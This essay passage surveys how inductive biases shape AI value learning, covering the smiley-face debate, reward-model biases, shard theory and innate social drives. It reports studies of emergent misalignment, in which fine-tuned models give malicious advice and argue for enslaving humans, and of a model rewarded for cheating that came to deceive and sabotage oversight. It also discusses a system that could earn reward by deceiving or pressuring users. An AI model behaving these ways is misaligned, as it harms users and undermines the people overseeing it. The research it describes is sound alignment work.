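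It is also debatable whether the mazes test concepts, since Alice has the concept of an unlocked building and just doesn't know that this one is unlocked. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) has a better example. Young children think that pouring juice into a taller, thinner glass makes more of it. If a child insists on the tall glass, an adult who assumes the child understands volume might conclude that she cares about the shape of her glass, when she only wants more juice.

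Machines can have unfamiliar concepts too. In one case the paper cites, an image classifier had learned to label pictures with snow in the background "wolf". A machine can therefore use our words without sharing our concepts, a problem Rane and colleagues connect with Quine's "gavagai". They conclude that machines must share our concepts before we try to give them our values. Learning our values does depend on sharing our concepts, but it is less clear that the concepts must come first, since their own model infers both at the same time. An adult and a child can also agree to share the juice equally before they agree about which glass holds more.

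### Smiles and smiley faces

In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to give machines good values. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that they were rewarded when people were happy and punished when people were unhappy.

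Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, asked whether such a machine would count a tiny smiley face as a smile. If it did, a powerful enough machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that even simple networks could learn to tell a smiley face from a human one. He accused Yudkowsky of assuming that a machine could be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to make this easy distinction.

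Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* (2008) that being able to tell two things apart does not determine whether they belong in the same category. Someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although they can tell paint from skin. Suppose a machine is trained on photographs of smiles labelled "yes" and photographs of frowns, cats, boats and cars labelled "no". A concept of smiling that includes microscopic smiley faces fits these labels as well as one that excludes them, so which one the machine learns depends on its inductive bias. This is the same problem as with the eight toys, but with vastly more possible categories.

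Hibbard could have added smiley faces to the examples, labelled "no", but Yudkowsky thought this would not address the underlying difficulty. We exclude smiley faces because a galaxy filled with them would be worthless to us, so the boundary of the category depends on our other values. New technology also creates cases that the examples do not cover. Pictures from ancient Greece of living and dead people would not teach a machine whether it is murder to switch off a patient's life support, because nobody then was on life support. Yudkowsky added that even a perfect concept of a human smile would be dangerous, since a powerful machine could force people's faces into permanent smiles.

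His point about labelled photographs is sound, and Hibbard does not answer it by accusing him of contradiction. But counting the categories that fit the data is a poor way to predict which one a learner will choose. Children could give "dog" an enormous number of meanings, yet nearly all settle on much the same one. A learner with similar biases, or with much richer data than labelled photographs, might do the same for "smile" or even "good".

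Large language models have such data. They learn from text in which people discuss happiness, fairness and harm in a vast range of real and imagined cases, and they can readily explain why a galaxy of smiley faces would not make anyone happy. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that OpenAI's model GPT-4 could already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person. He distinguished three achievements:

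- understanding human values;
- providing a usable function that reports how good an outcome is;
- being motivated to bring good outcomes about.

Barnett claimed that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had expected the function to be hard to produce, and that this had turned out to be easier than they thought. He did not claim that GPT-4 had the motivation, or that they had expected machines never to understand values.

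Those colleagues, including Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, stress that recognising a category differs from being motivated by it. Soares has written that most of the difficulty lies in directing a powerful system towards any chosen goal. Their point is a good reason not to infer a model's motives from its answers to moral questions, but it is incomplete as history. *Magical Categories* describes the "real problem" as "one of communication", meaning how to convey the boundaries of categories such as "good". Yudkowsky also warned there about a machine with a perfect concept of a smile, but Barnett is right that in 2008 Yudkowsky regarded conveying the category as a serious difficulty in itself.

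Looking back a year later, Barnett emphasised that language models usually do what their users mean, without taking instructions to a literal extreme. This is some evidence about how the models behave as well as what they recognise, but it comes mostly from ordinary requests. A function that rates outcomes as well as an average person could still fail if a powerful system searched for whatever the function rated highest. Suppose the function wrongly gives one outcome in a million a very high score. Someone who checked a few hundred outcomes would almost certainly miss the mistake, but a system that searched many millions would probably find it.

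Recognising a category also does not ensure that training will use it. A language model may be able to explain that longer answers are not always better, but if its reward model gives longer answers higher scores, further training will still make its answers longer.

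## What priors reward-trained models have and where they come from

Developers usually make a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and training it further to produce a score. The pretrained weights already bias the model towards some answers, and this bias can decide the score where the human comparisons don't determine it. Some researchers think that pretraining on well-chosen text supplies most of the biases a system needs to learn human values. Others think that designers would need to build some biases into a system trained mainly by reward, as evolution did for people.

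### Love and freedom

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models, each built on a language model from Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama family. They had each reward model score every possible one-word answer in its vocabulary to 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half of the versions asked about the worst thing instead. In an earlier study of two reward models that one developer had trained on the same comparisons, the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom".

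To measure such differences, Christian and colleagues used 263 words that psychologists associate either with agency (individual achievement, as in "success") or with communion (relationships, as in "friends"). The Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Both families still favoured communion among their ten highest-scoring words, which included on average five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama models.

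Different developers had trained most of these models on different data, so the researchers also trained their own, using a small model from each family with the same comparisons and training settings. When they trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing and never closed. In further runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, more data reduced the gap, and the researchers estimate that it takes about 100,000 or more to mitigate it. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, favoured communion even more than those built on Gemma, and still differed from those built on the other two families after 100,000 comparisons.

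The pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to the words. This is good evidence that the bias begins in pretraining, but it doesn't show what causes it, because the two families differ in both design and training text. It is also unclear how much a preference between single words affects the scores of ordinary answers, which are much longer.

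The gap's persistence is less surprising if we think of pretraining as a prior. Evidence overrides a prior only where it is relevant, and comparisons between answers about cooking or programming provide little evidence about whether love is greater than freedom.

The starting model matters again when developers use the scores to train a language model. The standard method penalises the language model for moving far from its original behaviour, and in the ideal case the result is

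P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × exp(β × reward)

where β determines how much the reward counts. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior. Suppose the original model is three times as likely to answer "Love" as "Freedom", the reward model puts "Freedom" one point ahead, and β is 1. Training multiplies the odds of "Freedom" by about 2.7, so "Love" is still slightly more likely, by 1.1 to 1. Biases from pretraining therefore enter twice, through the language model and through the reward model that trains it.

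### Length, layout and flattery

Other biases of reward models concern the form of an answer. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses "inductive bias" in a narrower sense than usual, for features such as length that correlate with people's choices without making an answer better.

Li and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons in which the preferred answers were on average 84 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than the rejected ones. On a separate test, the model still tended to give longer answers higher scores, with a correlation of 0.53. This preference may have come from the language model it was built on. It could also have come from the training data, because a few very long rejected answers could produce that average even if the longer answer was preferred in most pairs. Or the longer answers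 in the test may have been better. The researchers tried to correct the preference by penalising the reward model if its internal activity revealed which of two answers was longer. This reduced the correlation only to 0.47, though the other methods they tried did worse.

The source of a bias towards bold type and lists was much clearer, because the researchers put it there. They added about 500 comparisons in which the "better" answer was the same text in bold, and about 1,000 that favoured lists in a similar way, to about 71,600 ordinary ones. The reward model then preferred bold text 89 per cent of the time and lists 92.5 per cent, compared with 49 and 52.5 per cent without the added pairs, so the bias came from the comparisons and not from pretraining. A few hundred pairs were probably enough because the two answers in each pair differed only in layout, so nothing else could explain the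 label. For the same reason, such pairs are especially damaging when the labels are wrong.

A less reliable cue had a weaker effect. In another experiment, Li and colleagues added the opening "Yes, you are right" to one answer in 80 per cent of the training pairs, choosing the preferred answer 70 per cent of the time. The reward model picked the better answer in 86.4 per cent of ordinary test pairs, but in only 79.7 per cent when the worse answer began with the flattering phrase. The researchers' remedy raised these figures to 87.2 and 86.2 per cent.

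Whether a feature is an unwanted bias depends on what people value. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) analysed a well-known set of comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic, with 160,800 pairs for training. Preferred answers were only slightly longer on average than the others (956 characters against 940) and about as likely to refuse a request. Yet giving the study's best reward model explicit measures of length, toxicity, refusal and similarity to the question raised the proportion of pairs it ranked correctly from 72 to 83 per cent. Adding length alone raised it to 75 per cent. The text already contained this information, so the model had evidently not learned to make the best use of it from the comparisons.

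Oprea and Bâra added a feature that Li and colleagues tried to remove. Both approaches could be sensible, since people may want a long answer to one question and a short answer to another. But a model that predicts people's choices better may not have learned what they would endorse.

### How a narrow lesson spreads

Developers can also learn which generalisations a model favours by training it on a narrow task and testing it on different ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security flaws. The models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and argued that AI should enslave humans, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), this did not happen when the code was secure or when the request framed the insecure code as educational.

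At least two lessons fit the training data equally well, "write insecure code" and "be harmful". The data contained no ordinary conversations that could show which was intended. The educational version helps to explain which lesson the models learned, because it also taught models to write insecure code, but for an innocent purpose. The models therefore seem to have generalised from what the answers implied about the assistant, not just from the code.

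*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect with other kinds of bad answer. The researchers trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After the car maintenance training, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions that included robbing a bank. The researchers also trained o3-mini by reward alone, giving wrong answers higher scores, and the bad behaviour spread again. Since a score carries so little information, they infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

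They looked for that representation by comparing the model's internal activity before and after the training. Several patterns that had grown stronger corresponded to unpleasant characters. Strengthening one of these, which they called the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers. Weakening it suppressed such answers in the models trained on bad advice.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, asked where such personas come from. They trained four smaller models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Afterwards, 17 to 35 per cent of the models' answers to a set of open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.5 per cent after training on good advice about the same subjects. Strengthening a single pattern in one of the well-behaved models raised its figure to 62 per cent.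 The researchers then searched a million web pages for the ones that most activated the harmful patterns, and found many stories of villains and domination.

Further training on those pages did not reliably make the models misaligned, but training on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. Stories about villains may therefore help form the persona during pretraining, but training on more of them is not enough to bring it out. The form of the training examples also matters, or perhaps the way language models phrase things.

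The Rescorla-Wagner rule illustrates why training on a narrow task might change a model's behavior more broadly. Suppose a model's tendency to give a harmful answer is the sum of two strengths, one that applies to every request and one that applies only to requests for code. Under the rule, training on insecure code raises both from 0 to 0.5, as in the example of the dog and the ball. The tendency is then 1 for code and 0.5 for everything else. To change only its answers to code requests, the model would have to raise the code strength to 1 and leave the other at 0. The broader change is smaller if we measure size by adding the squares of the changes in the two strengths, which gives 0.5 for the broader change and 1 for the narrow one.

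Real networks are much more complicated, but research on them suggests the same thing. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite a comparison in which Soligo and colleagues found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues also looked for a narrow solution by training a model on risky financial advice several times, each time with a different schedule for the size of the learning steps. They hoped one run would learn the advice equally well but generalize it less. None was meaningfully better. This is modest evidence, since they tried only a few schedules with one model and one set of advice.

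They also tested how far the result depends on the model's state before the narrow training. Some questions produced much more harmful answers than others, and the researchers could predict between 20 and 50 per cent of this variation from the activity each question caused in the model beforehand. They also trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the answers with the most votes or those with the fewest. The unpopular answers caused more misalignment, but the popular ones also caused some. Good chemistry answers are unlikely to teach a model to act like a villain, so part of the effect may come from the model losing what it learned in earlier safety training.

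Emergent misalignment may also be more fragile than the first reports suggested. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 good examples could reverse it. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trained one model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment, and further training on risky advice then had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. With answers of similar length, risky advice could misalign the model again. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes the effect in another model as infrequent but broad in content.

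These results count against the idea that training on a little bad advice reliably turns a model malicious. We can still learn about inductive bias from the effect, because even an occasional harmful answer to an unrelated question goes well beyond anything in the training data.

### Changing the prior

If pretraining supplies the prior, different text should produce a different prior. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training medium-sized language models from scratch. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent artificial documents, which showed AI systems in difficult situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

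The researchers then gave the models more than 4,000 dilemmas, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, the model had to design its successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The researchers based some dilemmas on articles about AI safety and others on textbooks. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

| Pretraining text | Dilemmas from articles | Dilemmas from textbooks |
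|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI mostly removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

The figures for articles overstate how much the models generalised, because the researchers had generated thousands of documents about situations like each of those dilemmas. They generated none for the textbook dilemmas, so the fall from 40 to 6 per cent there is better evidence of generalisation. A model that chose at random would score 50 per cent, so the 45 per cent for ordinary text shows little leaning either way.

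All four models then received the same further training, including training on human-preference-style comparisons. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned option 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI. But the model whose pretraining included text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one, so later training does not simply preserve the models' initial ranking. It is uncertain whether a model that picks the right option in a written dilemma would act on it in practice.

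Designers can shape a model's prior by choosing its training text, without specifying any values in code. This works because the text describes people's values and the model learns to imitate it. A system that learned mainly from rewards would not have this advantage, and some researchers look to the human brain for priors to use in such systems.

### What a genome can build in

Evolution had to give people useful motives through a genome that is fixed before the brain learns anything. In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that this severely limits which values can be innate. He compared this problem to one facing engineers who want an AI to value trees. They may be confident that the trained network will have a concept of a tree, but before training they can't know which connections will encode it, so they can't yet write a program that finds the concept and attaches a reward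 to it.

Turner thinks that the same is true of death. A child learns what death is, and the neurons that come to represent it need not be in the same place in every brain. The genome therefore cannot contain an instruction to produce fear whenever those neurons are active. He thinks the genome can build in rewards for simple signals, such as sweetness or pain, and general biases in how the brain learns. Fear of death would have to develop from these through experience.

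Turner's argument applies only to learned concepts, so its scope depends on how many concepts people learn rather than have from birth. If Spelke is right that infants begin with a system for representing agents and their goals, evolution could have attached rewards to that system's output without having to locate a learned concept. A nativist can therefore accept Turner's argument and still believe that some social values are innate.

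Quintin Pope and Turner developed shard theory, also in 2022, to explain how values could grow from simple rewards. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those where it led to reward. When a toddler drinks juice, the sugar triggers a reward that strengthens whatever she did to get the juice, such as reaching for a cup in front of her. As she learns more about her surroundings, the same influence can affect her plans, leading her to go to the kitchen or ask her father for juice. She has come to want juice, not the reward signal in her brain. According to the theory, an adult's values are a large collection of these influences, which it describes as competing and bargaining with one another.

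Shard theory is an empiricist theory of values, much as Smith's theory of trained attention is an empiricist theory of word learning. It explains well why people's values depend on the situation and why few people care directly about spreading their genes. But the same rewards could also have led the toddler to value sweetness, the cup or her father's attention. To explain why people everywhere come to care about friendship and fairness, the theory has to rely on people having similar rewards, similar experiences and a shared bias in how they generalise from them.

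### Finding a concept by its cues

Turner's argument assumes that the genome would have to specify where a concept is located in the brain. But the genome might instead store a few cues that identify the concept, much as people can find a book from a few facts about it without knowing its place on the shelf. In principle, 20 yes-or-no cues are enough to single out one concept among a million, if each cue rules out half of the remaining candidates.

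Jacob Cannell, who also writes on AI alignment, has proposed a mechanism of this kind, in which a crude innate detector responds to some examples of the right thing and the brain then attaches value to whichever learned concept best matches the detector's activity. Similarly, newly hatched chicks tend to approach objects with the head and neck of a bird, and then learn to recognise the particular bird they are following. The innate cue is too crude to identify their mother, but she is usually the nearest thing that fits it.

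Monkeys' fear of snakes shows how such cues might guide learning. In experiments that Michael Cook and Susan Mineka published in 1989, laboratory-raised monkeys that initially had no fear of snakes watched edited videos in which another monkey seemed afraid of either a toy snake or flowers. The monkeys that saw the snake version became afraid of snakes, but those that saw the flower version did not become afraid of flowers. The monkeys had apparently inherited a readiness to learn one fear rather than the other. Turner allows this sort of learning bias, but it requires the brain to have some innate way of telling a snake from a flower.

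The objection is therefore strong for things that look, sound or smell distinctive, but weaker for death. Stillness, cold and the smell of decay could lead a brain to a concept of a corpse, but not obviously to the idea of one's own death. Several learned concepts may also fit the same cues, in which case something other than the cues has to determine which one is selected.

### Whether heritable values must be innate

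Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, raised a different objection in 2022, that human values are heritable. Researchers usually estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who have nearly all their genes in common, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. A simple formula is

heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

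Suppose identical twins' political views have a correlation of 0.6 and fraternal twins' views a correlation of 0.4. Heritability is then 0.4, so 40 per cent of the variation in views is associated with genetic differences. On the same assumptions, the twins' shared home accounts for another 20 per cent, and everything else for the remaining 40.

Twin studies regularly find that political and religious attitudes are substantially heritable in adults, and that the influence of the shared home fades after childhood. Miller argued that this is hard to reconcile with shard theory, because if people's values came from rewards and experience, the family they grew up in should matter more and their genes less.

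However, heritability describes what makes people differ, not how any of them came to have the trait. Genes affect how bitter Brussels sprouts taste, so a dislike of sprouts can be heritable even though no gene represents a sprout. Similarly, someone whose genes make approval especially rewarding, or risk especially frightening, may learn different political values from her neighbour. Adults also choose their own friends and surroundings more than children do, which could explain why the influence of the home fades. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's innate drives, gave a similar reply in 2023, arguing that people learn by reward throughout their lives but that their genes determine what they find rewarding.

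This answers Miller's argument, but it makes it somewhat less likely that the innate rewards are few and simple. If differences in innate reward can lead people to different views on religion or authority, the rewards probably concern more than sugar and pain.

### Designing social drives

Byrnes thinks some of them are specifically social. He divides the brain into a large part that learns nearly everything from experience, including the cortex, and a smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that contains innate drives. The smaller part has no access to learned concepts such as "my friend is sad", which is the problem Turner described. Byrnes's solution resembles the proposal about cues. The smaller part can detect a few simple things, such as a human face or voice, and the larger part learns to predict when those detectors will respond. After enough practice, thinking about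 a friend can set off reactions that once required seeing one.

Byrnes concludes that a powerful AI system trained by reinforcement learning would need drives that do a similar job, and that it would not acquire them just by living among people. In 2025 he applied this to a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, who expected future systems to learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable results and user feedback. Byrnes objected that such a system would have no reason to care about the users themselves. If the reward depends on a user reporting that she is satisfied, the system can earn it by helping her, but also by deceiving or pressuring her.

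Later that year, Byrnes described two drives that he thinks people have and such a system would lack. One makes the happiness of someone we care about rewarding and their suffering unpleasant. The other makes it rewarding to believe that people we admire would approve of us, even if they aren't there to see what we do. He doesn't claim that copying these drives would be enough. Sympathy can lead people to avoid thinking about those who suffer, or to regard them as less than human, and the wish for approval can turn into a pursuit of status. More generally, he recommends that researchers study how to design reward functions as a subject in its own right.

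Byrnes and those who rely on pretraining disagree partly about which systems will matter. Byrnes accepts that today's language models get much of their behaviour from imitating people, and his warning is mainly about systems that would get their abilities from reinforcement learning instead. But developers also use reinforcement learning on language models, so those who rely on pretraining need the inherited prior to survive it. The evidence on this is mixed. In Christian and colleagues' experiments, biases from pretraining persisted through training on tens of thousands of human comparisons. But Wang and colleagues made o3-mini broadly misaligned just by rewarding it for wrong answers. When they rewarded a model for cheating on real programming tasks, it became more inclined to deceive and to sabotage oversight, though it did not become misaligned in general.

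Byrnes's alternative is harder to assess because he has not specified a reward function that would produce the drives he describes. His account of how the human brain produces them is a hypothesis, and neuroscientists have not yet identified most of the circuits it requires.
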